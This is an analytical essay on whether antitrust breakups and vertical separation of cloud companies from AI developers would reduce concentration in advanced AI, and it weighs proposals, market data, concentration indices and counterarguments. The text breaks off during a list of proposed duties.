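# Whether Breaking Up Companies Could Limit the Concentration of Advanced AI

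## What a breakup is and what is concentrated in advanced AI

A breakup is a legally forced division of one company into two or more independently owned ones. Courts and governments have mostly ordered breakups under competition law (called antitrust in the US) to bring rivals into a market that one firm dominated. In AI, a handful of companies own most of the computing power that advanced systems need, and a slightly different handful train the most capable models. In *AI and Market Concentration*, von Thun, Radsch and Nie of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, call on governments to order divestitures in the industry. They give economic reasons, and they also fear that so much private power will weaken democracies. Others worry about the safety of the technology itself, which is a different problem from market power. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other, or make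 it worse.

### The remedies

Competition lawyers sort remedies by whether they change who owns a business or only how the business behaves. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, gives the standard American examples. (Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, was sceptical of breakups and had consulted for Microsoft while it fought one, but the classification is conventional.)

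A *horizontal breakup* divides a company into successors that do the same thing and can compete with each other. The usual example is the dissolution of the Standard Oil trust in 1911. The trust had to give the shares of its member companies to its own stockholders, which resulted in several oil refiners. *Vertical separation* divides a company between stages of a supply chain. After the Paramount case of 1948, the big American film companies had to give up their cinema chains but continued to make and distribute films.

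*Divestiture* is the forced sale or spin-off of a particular business, asset or shareholding. An order that Amazon sell its shares in the AI company Anthropic would be a divestiture, though Anthropic would stay whole. Many writers, including Crandall, also use the word for full breakups, because courts usually break up a company by making it sell off parts of itself.

A *conduct remedy* changes a company's behaviour and leaves its ownership intact. For instance, courts have banned "block booking", in which a distributor made cinemas take a bundle of films to get the one they wanted. In AI, a court could similarly order a cloud company to rent chips to rival developers on the same terms as it gives its own laboratory. The court order that sets the terms and duration of any remedy is called a *decree*, and the two sides often negotiate it.

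Courts order conduct remedies more often than structural ones. Crandall found 336 civil monopolization cases between 1890 and 1996 that the US government won or settled by decree. Of these, 172 ended in conduct remedies, 69 in compulsory licensing of patents and the like, and 95 in structural remedies. Most of the structural orders undid mergers or arrangements between separate firms. Only four or five broke up a single firm that had reached its position without merging or conspiring, and today's AI developers are closer to that situation.

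### Who holds what

The AI industry has four layers: chips, the cloud companies that put chips in data centres and rent them out, the developers that train models, and the applications that people use. *Compute* is the usual word for the chips and data centres together.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia sells to almost everyone, but its top four or five customers supplied about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google is the main exception to dependence on Nvidia because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and mostly uses those.

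Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google took 67% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to market researchers cited in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon remained the largest in the third quarter, with $46 billion of a $168 billion market, while Google's cloud sales doubled in a year, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). But much cloud spending has nothing to do with AI, so compute is the better measure here. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

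The third layer consists of *frontier developers*, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Five American developers stand out for compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The amount of compute they use differs greatly from the amount they own. The table below compares the two in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and, for the companies listed after Google, from Epoch's numbers as longform.social relayed them. The usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

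| Company | AI compute owned, end of 2025 (millions) | Compute its frontier developer used (millions, with 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55), Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | about 2.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| Oracle | just over 1 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
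| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| SpaceXAI | most of what it used | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

These figures are year-old estimates, and OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute during 2026, so the order of the developers has quite possibly changed. The split between owners and renters has changed less. Anthropic and OpenAI still rent most of the compute they use.

The boundaries of the application layer are the hardest to define. Developers sell their own products (OpenAI alone serves around a billion people), Google builds models into its search engine, and thousands of other firms build on models that they rent. Cloud companies also sell developers' models through their marketplaces, where they bill the customer, take a fee and pass the rest to the developer. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes'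 *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Google has a large position in every layer, which makes it the obvious candidate for vertical separation. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to separate, because their links to the layers below are shareholdings and contracts.

### Shareholdings and contracts

Under the terms proposed just before its stock-market flotation in November 2026, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%. Neither stake carries ordinary votes, so the two cloud companies get a share of the profits but little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects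 a majority of the board.

Their leverage comes from supplying computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum sums that Anthropic has promised to pay whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that all its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by the 10 November filing. By comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion.

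Some of the rest goes to a direct competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes deals for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres of its own to depend less on companies that, it told investors, "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that these suppliers could put their own need for compute first.

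OpenAI is similarly tied to companies that both invest in it and sell to it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's accounts, and took in $24.1 billion of revenue from it in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in a funding round that valued it at $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). By July Amazon had paid in full and owned roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. At the same time, OpenAI was to buy from two of these investors, using two gigawatts of Amazon's own chips and five gigawatts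 of capacity with Nvidia, Cloud Wars reports. OpenAI does spread its purchases, though, and Converge Digest lists five cloud companies, including Google, among its suppliers.

Several of these investors own stakes in competing AI developers. Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, alongside up to $10 billion from Nvidia. Microsoft recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic shares in a single quarter (Microsoft, 2026).

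If a court divided OpenAI in two by giving every shareholder stock in both successors, as the Standard Oil order did, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would own parts of both companies as well as parts of Anthropic. Both companies would probably also keep renting computing power from the same cloud providers. Unless the court's order addressed these shareholdings and contracts, the two companies would be much less independent than two unrelated competitors.

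### Sales, compute and capability

"Concentration" in AI can refer to sales, compute or capability. Concentration of sales, which competition authorities ordinarily measure, is about which companies receive the revenue in a given layer. Concentration of compute is about who owns or uses the chips. Concentration of capability is about how many independent organisations can train or run a frontier model, and how far behind the next ones are.

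Owning compute, using it and having capable models often do not go together. Microsoft and Amazon each own more compute than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates their internal laboratories well behind those of Google and Meta. Oracle owns many chips but uses them mainly to serve tenants. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that a developer with fewer resources can still compete in capability, and gives the leading Chinese laboratories as the example.

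Frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at under 4 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. Companies use the rest to recommend videos, place advertisements, answer searches and serve other cloud customers. The owners could use much of it to train models instead, so more companies could join the frontier than are on it now.

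Sales are a natural measure of concentration when the concern is prices and consumer choice, but capability and compute matter more for safety. A company with a small market share and an exceptionally capable model could be much more dangerous than one with a large share and an ordinary model. Courts have more experience dividing customers and buildings than dividing capability, which lies partly in what staff know and partly in a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

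### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI: square each firm's market share in percentage points and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. A market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 scores

1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If a court splits the largest firm into halves of 20 each, the 1,600 becomes 400 + 400, and the index falls to 2,200. If the halves later merge, the index rises by 800 again, since merging firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab*. Concentration can also return without a merger. If one half grows to 35 while the other shrinks to 5, the index rises to 2,650, reversing more than half of the improvement without anyone violating the decree. The term *re-consolidation* covers both routes, as well as shared ownership and contracts that bind the successors together again.

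Epoch's estimates allow a rough calculation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI compute. If the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, the five largest owners contribute roughly 1,240 points, and everyone else adds at most about 150 if no other owner is bigger than Oracle. Ownership of compute therefore falls short of 1,800, the line for a "highly concentrated" market in the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, even though five owners hold 71% of it. If the market is defined as only the compute that the five American frontier developers use, the index is about 2,220, and splitting OpenAI in half would lower it to about 1,810. This second market overstates concentration because it leaves out Chinese developers and all smaller ones. Still, a court could reach either verdict on the same data depending on which market it chose, and a lot of antitrust litigation is about that choice.

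The index also leaves out most of the contracts and shareholdings described earlier. Amazon's stakes in two competing developers, for example, do not raise it. An HHI is a reasonable gauge of a horizontal breakup but close to useless for vertical separation. If Google had to spin off DeepMind, and DeepMind kept renting the same chips, neither of the two AI figures above would change.

### When firms can hold a cartel together

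Another reason to want more firms is that collusion becomes harder as their number grows. In a textbook model, *n* equal firms sell identical products and fix the monopoly price, which earns them a joint profit of π per period, or π/*n* each. Any firm can cheat by charging slightly less and take the whole market for one period. A price war then follows, and no firm earns a profit again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's.

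1. Staying in the cartel is worth (π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (*n*(1 − δ)).
2. Cheating is worth π.
3. Staying therefore pays when π / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, that is, when δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms can sustain the cartel if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Three firms need about 0.67, and six need about 0.83. The threshold rises because each additional firm reduces every member's share of the cartel's profit, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

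The condition looks easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.91, which is enough for six firms. Slow detection makes it harder. If the others need *T* years to notice the cheating, the condition becomes δ^*T* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, and at the same interest rate two firms could tolerate a delay of about seven years, three firms about four, and six firms slightly less than two. Unequal market shares also make the condition harder to meet. If the cartel keeps everyone's share where it was, the smallest firm has the most to gain from cheating, and it stays in only if δ is at least 1 minus its share. In the market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, δ must therefore be at least 0.9. Splitting the largest firm in half lowers the HHI by 800 but leaves that threshold unchanged.

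AI developers might also make agreements that many people would welcome, such as to slow down or to hold to common safety limits. Like a price cartel, such a *joint restraint* requires each member to give up an immediate advantage for a shared benefit later. A larger number of developers would probably make it harder to keep, especially if a secret training run took long to discover. By this reasoning, a breakup that protected customers from price-fixing would also hinder cooperation on safety. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, because a government can enforce a safety agreement, whereas it prosecutes a price cartel.

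The parallel is also loose because a developer that broke a joint restraint might gain a lead so large that the others could never punish it.

### Two separate questions

More than a century of evidence from oil, film, telephones and other industries helps show whether a breakup lowers market concentration for long. An answer needs to cover mergers between successor companies, uneven growth, common shareholders and supply contracts, because concentration can return through any of them.

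Whether lower concentration would make AI safer depends on how carefully a larger number of independent developers would work, whether they could agree on limits, and how much harm any one of them could do alone. A breakup that lasted for fifty years would not settle this. The history of industrial breakups offers much less evidence on these questions, and someone could consistently believe that breakups work well as competition policy and that breaking up AI developers would be a mistake.

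## The case for breaking up AI companies

Most proposals to break up AI companies involve vertical separation, usually between cloud computing and model development. Far fewer would divide one frontier developer into several competing ones. The main argument for vertical separation is that a company that both rents out computing power and sells AI models has a reason to treat other developers badly, and that separating ownership would remove that reason. Many supporters also argue that companies this large escape public control.

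### The proposals

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called for a separation in a February 2024 speech, published by her office as *Warren Urges Stronger Antitrust Enforcement to Break Up Big Tech Companies* (2024). The Open Markets Institute made its own case that October in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, lists several possible separations in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) offers the most detailed plan and includes a draft bill for Congress. Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which develops proposals on economic regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told a journalist who asked that he wanted to break up OpenAI, according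 to Axios' *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up* (2025).

| Who | What they would separate | Main aims | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds from large language models | Prices and entry; political power | None |
| von Thun and Hanley | Cloud from AI services; models from operating systems; chips from cloud | Prices and entry; political power | None |
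| AI Now Institute | Cloud from models; cloud from the rest of each technology giant; model developers from other AI markets; chip designers from investments in developers | Prices and entry | None |
| Ramzanali | Cloud from AI models, AI applications and software services | Prices and entry; national security | 12 months after enactment |
| Sanders | OpenAI, in a way he did not specify | Jobs, social harms, superintelligent AI | None |

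Warren's plan would require Google to sell DeepMind or close it, and she did not say which. The number of frontier developers would stay the same if Google sold DeepMind and fall by one if Google closed it.

The AI Now Institute's rule on chip designers would affect Nvidia, which agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Amazon also design chips, so a broad version of the rule could make them sell their shares in Anthropic too. But the AI Now Institute offers its list only as examples of what separation "may look like", and von Thun and Hanley are similarly tentative about two of their three proposals.

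Ramzanali's draft bill is precise enough to apply to real companies. It would ban any company that sells basic cloud services from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, except for models that only help run the cloud itself. Control means having at least 25% of the stock, the profits or the board seats. A beneficial interest means access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. The separated companies could not share directors or staff.

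Nearly every part of Amazon, Microsoft and Google uses AI, so the practical result would be three stand-alone cloud companies. DeepMind would probably stay with Google's search engine. The effect on shareholdings is harder to predict. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI at the end of 2025 was above the ownership threshold, though OpenAI's later sale of new shares may have brought it below. Amazon and Google each own about 14% of Anthropic, well below the threshold. Those stakes would count only if they came with influence over Anthropic's strategy or access to its sensitive information. Amazon and Google may well have one or both, because they are Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power.

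The bill also exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves. Ramzanali acknowledges that this would leave companies such as Meta integrated. As drafted, the exemption would also let Google comply by keeping all its chips for its own models instead of renting some to outsiders. Google probably wouldn't do this because its cloud business is too valuable, but if it did, it would badly hurt Anthropic, which depends on Google for much of its computing capacity.

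### Why a cloud owner might favour its own models

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, much of it from companies that sell competing models. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, competition-law scholars Stucke and Ezrachi (2025) write that such a supplier could refuse or degrade service to a rival, raise the rival's costs, or bundle its own model with its cloud contracts. They quote Microsoft's chief executive as saying of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them."

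The same reasoning applies one layer up, between models and applications. Suppose a language-learning app runs on Google's model, and Google then launches its own language app. Google could make the first app harder to find in its app store, or give it access only to a weaker model. When Stucke and Ezrachi wrote, OpenAI, Google and Meta already had some restrictions of this kind in their terms of service, which limited customers' use of the companies' models to build competing ones.

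Having the means to hurt a rival does not by itself give a company a motive. A cloud company earns money from the developers that rent its chips, and loses it if they shrink. Competition economists weigh the two effects with a calculation called vertical arithmetic. Suppose that bad service makes a rival developer lose $100 of sales. Let *m* be the cloud company's lost profit on the computing power behind those sales, *M* its profit on $100 of sales of its own model, and *D* the share of the lost sales that move to that model. Bad service pays if

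*D* × *M* > *m*.

If *m* is $15 and *M* is $50 (both figures are invented), bad service is profitable when more than 30% of the lost sales move to the cloud company's own model. This threshold is lower when chips are short, because the company can immediately rent the freed capacity to someone else. *m* then falls towards zero, and even a small gain in its own sales is worthwhile. If the cloud company owns 14% of the rival, and the rival would have earned $40 on the lost sales, the cloud company loses another $5.60 and the threshold rises to about 41%.

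Google's stake in Anthropic weakens its motive to harm Anthropic. Amazon probably has even less motive, because its own models lag behind and few customers would switch to them.

Vertical separation sets *M* to zero. A stand-alone cloud company has no model of its own to sell, so it gains nothing by driving customers away from another company's model. This is the core of the case for separation, and I find it convincing, but contracts can bring the motive back. If a stand-alone cloud company took a larger cut of one developer's sales than of another's, it would again gain by steering customers towards the first. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden raised concerns about such ties in letters to Google and Microsoft about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

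### Ownership rules and conduct rules

Instead of breaking up a cloud company, regulators could impose a conduct remedy that forbids it to discriminate against rival models. Supporters of a breakup object that the company would still profit from favouring its own model, so it would look for ways around the rule. Von Thun and Hanley call conduct remedies "easy to evade and easily outpaced by market developments". They point out that the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for failing to keep its promise to show users a choice of browsers. Google largely designed the remedies in its own European cases, and critics accused it of not complying with them.

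Discrimination would be especially hard to detect in cloud computing. Ramzanali counts 356 products at Amazon's cloud business and more than 300 at Microsoft's. Big customers negotiate private discounts by promising to spend a certain amount, and others receive free credits. Because so few customers get the same terms, a regulator would struggle to show that one developer's price or place in the queue was unfair. The regulator could much more easily check whether one company owns both the cloud and the model.

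Cloud companies would still need policing after separation. A stand-alone cloud company could overcharge everyone or give its largest customer the best chips. Ramzanali's bill therefore adds conduct rules. Cloud companies would have to publish their prices, and they could not offer volume discounts or free credits, or charge customers for moving their data elsewhere. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, the Open Markets Institute also asks the EU for both fair-access rules and separation. It would accept functional separation, in which the cloud business keeps its owner but operates at arm's length. That is much closer to a conduct remedy than to a breakup, and it would leave the owner's motive in place.

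Ramzanali also argues that a breakup need not hurt shareholders. The parent would exchange one asset for another, and an independent cloud company might win customers who do not want to buy from a competitor.

### Acting early

Proponents want governments to act before the market settles. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market open to newcomers is far easier than reopening it later. They expect popular models to gain from a feedback loop, in which having more developers build on a model lets its owner collect more data to improve it, which attracts still more developers. Customers also become reluctant to switch once a model has adapted to their preferences.

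Antitrust cases are slow. The European Commission spent seven years investigating how Google favoured its own shopping service, and the appeals lasted until September 2024. In *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, Von Thun and Hanley called on governments to act while the AI industry was still young.

A legislature can act faster than a court because it does not have to prove that a company broke the law. Congress has used this power on whole industries. As Ramzanali recounts, it barred railroads from owning coal mines in 1906 and separated banks from securities businesses in 1933. Bills from 2021 and 2023 to separate the businesses of digital platforms did not pass.

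The drawback of acting early is that nobody yet knows whether the market will settle as proponents fear. Axios pointed out that OpenAI was ten years old when Sanders called for its breakup, while AT&T was 99 when it was broken up. Stucke and Ezrachi themselves list several developments that could keep the market open, including cheaper computing, better open models and easier switching. On breakups, they write only that structural separation "may need to be explored more often".

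Events since 2024 fit both views. The largest owners' share of AI compute has grown, but Anthropic has become one of the leading developers while renting compute from several of its competitors. That seems unlikely to have happened if the cloud companies had been denying it the chips it needed.

### Political power

The political argument would hold even if the big companies charged low prices and treated every rival fairly. In June 2026, Warren told an Open Markets conference that when a few chief executives run an industry, "a handful of people dictate" what others watch and eat, and perhaps soon what their jobs look like. She described companies that used donations and lobbying to get mergers approved, and asked Congress to mandate structural separation in vertically integrated companies, according to *Warren Calls on Congress and Antitrust Enforcers to Take on Corporate Power* (2026).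 She did not name an AI company to break up. In her 2024 speech, she said technology companies also gain influence by telling lawmakers that AI is too complex for outsiders to regulate, much as banks did with financial products after the 2008 crash.

European proponents also worry about dependence on foreign companies. "Europe wouldn't outsource its power grid to three foreign corporations", von Thun argued in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, a response to a proposed EU law. This is a reason to want European providers, or at least more providers, but turning Amazon's cloud business into a separate American company would do little to reduce that dependence.

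Vertical separation does little to address most of the political argument. A stand-alone Amazon Web Services would still be the world's largest cloud company, with plenty of money for lobbyists. Dividing the cloud companies or the developers horizontally would make each one smaller still, but the detailed proposals do not include this.

Sanders has since turned to public ownership as a remedy for the same worry. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he warns that a handful of billionaires could determine humanity's future with almost no democratic input. Fortune (2026) reports that he has OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in mind. Public ownership would give citizens a share of the profits, and perhaps of the votes, but it would leave the companies as large as before.

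### Safety and the missing details

Few of the proposals aim at the dangers of advanced AI. Ramzanali takes his reasons for separation from an academic paper by Lina Khan, who later led the US Federal Trade Commission. Her six reasons are to remove conflicts of interest, stop companies from using profits in one market to take over another, make the system resilient, promote diversity, limit concentrated power and keep the rules easy to administer. Resilience comes closest to safety, but Ramzanali is mostly concerned with cloud failures, such as those that have grounded flights. His plan would also weaken one possible safety measure. He wants Congress to approve a proposed rule that makes cloud companies verify their customers' identities, but drop its requirement to report on the training of AI models.

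Stucke and Ezrachi come closer to a safety argument. They write that if millions of people rely on one model, a flaw in it reaches all of them at once. More independent models would limit the damage from any single flaw, though separating cloud businesses from model businesses does not by itself create any new models. They also warn that competition can push companies to release models before dealing with the risks.

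Sanders included superintelligent AI among his worries when he endorsed breaking up OpenAI, but he called it "a deeper issue than that". In September 2026, he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

The proposals also leave out much of what a court would need to know. Only Ramzanali sets a deadline or gives a rough number of successors, which is at least two from each of the three cloud companies. None of the five proposals explains what should happen to model weights. In a vertical separation, the weights can go with the business that develops the models. But if OpenAI were split in two, either both successors would receive copies and start with identical products, or only one would and the other would start far behind.

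Even Ramzanali's bill does not specify how to divide data centres that serve both sides of a company. Google uses its chips for its search engine, DeepMind and its cloud customers. Whoever decided how many of those chips went with the cloud business would also decide how much computing power DeepMind kept.

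## The case against breaking up AI companies

Some opponents of breakups think AI is competitive enough already. Others accept that a large company could mistreat its rivals, but would rather forbid the mistreatment than divide the company. Those who worry mainly about safety object that a breakup could give more companies control of dangerous models.

### An open market

The fullest argument that the market is open comes from the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer scholars who compare AI developers to nineteenth-century railways. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, then

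*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

AI seems to fit the pattern of a natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. A second developer has to pay the training cost again, much as a second railway has to lay its own track along the same route.

Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large relative to the market. They estimate that training a leading model costs perhaps $1 billion and running it costs about $5 billion a year, against more than $10 billion in revenue. Several firms can sustain those costs. They also note that the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) over about eight months of 2025, while the model improved.

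Opponents' main argument is that followers can cheaply match the best model six months late, because better methods halve the cost of training to a given standard every eight months and performance rises very slowly with compute. The halving accounts for only part of the saving, since a $1 billion training run would still cost about $600 million after six months. Most of the saving comes from settling for a slightly worse model. If performance grew with the tenth root of compute (an invented figure), doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much compute, but a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still get 79% of the leader's performance.

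The essay's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained a better model than GPT-4 for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, also opposes intervention but puts DeepSeek's total cost near $500 million, including development and infrastructure. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out such costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's training run without redoing the research. Both points are fair, but a company that wants to continue following the leading developers has to keep paying for research.

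They also doubt that popularity will reinforce itself for AI products as it does for social networks. Models now improve mostly by training on problems with checkable answers, so well-designed problems matter more than a large stock of user data. This may not last. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes an area that closed developers could dominate, potentially by training directly on users' feedback.

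Finally, they think some market power is useful because companies fund research in the hope of temporary profits. Even if AI did turn out to be a natural monopoly, they would recommend doing "nothing, at least for now".

The essay addresses price regulation, public funding and similar measures, but does not discuss breakups or vertical integration. It also concedes that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models. It therefore gives a good reason not to split up OpenAI to lower prices, but says little about the more common proposal to separate cloud providers from model developers.

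### Partnerships with cloud companies

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, applies to clouds and AI models an old criticism of the idea that a monopolist gains by expanding into neighbouring markets. If customers will pay at most $100 for an AI service, and competing developers can supply everything except the computing for $40, a cloud monopolist can already charge $60 for the computing and collect all the profit. Buying a developer would not by itself increase that profit, so a monopolist that buys one probably expects to cut costs.

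Barnett accepts that, as an exception, a company may gain by shutting out a rival that is at least as efficient, as a US court found that Microsoft had done to the browser maker Netscape. The vertical arithmetic described earlier tests for this exception. He argues that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI doesn't fit it. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025 and its right of first refusal that October. OpenAI has rented computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has undercut Microsoft's prices for AI products. Without Microsoft's money and data centres, OpenAI might never have entered the market. If regulators blocked such partnerships, Barnett expects that model development would be confined to the few companies able to pay for it themselves.

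This is a strong objection to rules that would stop cloud companies from investing in developers, including the AI Now Institute's rule on chip designers and the broader readings of Ramzanali's bill. It is weaker against making Google sell DeepMind, which is already part of a platform. Recent fundraising supports both sides. Amazon and Nvidia promised most of the money in the OpenAI round described earlier, so platforms are still a very important source of funding, but Anthropic's public offering shows that a developer can also raise very large sums from the stock market.

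Market shares are a poor guide to whether a lead will last, because even a highly concentrated market can change leaders within three years. By Barnett's own figures, ChatGPT had 75% of the US chatbot market in December 2025, followed by Microsoft's Copilot with 9.4%, Perplexity with 7.4% and Google's Gemini with almost 6%. Those shares give a concentration index of about 5,800, more than three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports that among businesses that buy access to models, Anthropic has a 32% share, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. These three shares alone add up to about 2,050 points on the index, enough to put that market above the threshold too, yet Anthropic had only about 12% in 2023.

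### How far behind the followers are

Among followers, the lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Goldstein and Salib's estimate of six months seems, if anything, too high.

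Open models look weaker against closed ones on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also examined GLM-5.2 and called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

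All these gaps are measured against models that outsiders can test. But developers withhold some models or give them only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the true lead is probably longer.

A lead of a few months can also be worth a lot of money. Interconnects points out that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models make older tasks cheap. Only about four serious suppliers offer the newest abilities, but customers who can wait have many to choose from.

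The market for models therefore looks contestable for most uses. The same evidence is little help in judging whether the cloud market is too, because followers also need chips and often have to rent them. One of the followers, Amazon, is the largest cloud company.

### Duties instead of separation

A second group of opponents would regulate how model owners treat the businesses that depend on them. The economist Gaston Besanson has formally modeled this problem for *inference*, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

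In Besanson's model, a single provider sells access to its AI model and also runs an app of its own. Identical rival apps depend on that access. The provider chooses how good a service to give them (how fast and reliable, for instance), and consumers drift towards better and cheaper apps. The gap between the service it gives itself and the service it gives its rivals comes out as

gap = (1/γ) × [α*m* *S*(1 − *S* + *s*) − *pρη*/*q*].

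The first term in the brackets is the gain from having the better app. It grows with α, the share of an app's quality that depends on the AI model, and with *m*, the provider's profit margin on its own app. *S* is the market share of the provider's app, and *s* is the share of each rival. The second term is the loss of access fees when rivals give up or go elsewhere. *p* is the price of access, *ρ* is the chance that a rival enters, *η* is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and *q* is the quality rivals receive. γ is the cost of providing quality. Discrimination is profitable when the first term is larger.

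Besanson applies this to four companies as of April 2026. Google has the largest gap, 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by OpenAI at 0.20, and he would impose duties on both. He would only monitor Microsoft, which has enormous reach through Windows and Office but has begun to offer Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's. His result for Anthropic differs by product. The company earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models, so it has little reason to favour its consumer chatbot, but its programming tool competes with tools that others build on those models and deserves watching.

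Besanson describes these numbers as a comparative risk mapping that rests partly on his own judgement, not as estimates of what the companies do. They also don't follow from his formula. In the model, the quality that a provider gives its own app equals α*mS*(1 − *S*)/γ, and *S*(1 − *S*) is never more than a quarter. With his values for Google (α = 0.8, *m* = 0.4, γ = 1), that quality is at most 0.08. The gap cannot be larger than the quality itself, so a gap of 0.27 is impossible. The ranking of companies must therefore come from informal judgements about their reach and how hard it is to leave them, though those judgements may well be right.

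The proposed duties stand on firmer ground. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a companion essay with the same main title, propose three, and Besanson adds the last:

- A provider must not give its own products materially better service than it gives similar outside customers.
- When an AI assistant chooses between tools or services, the provider must keep records that show whether it favours its own.
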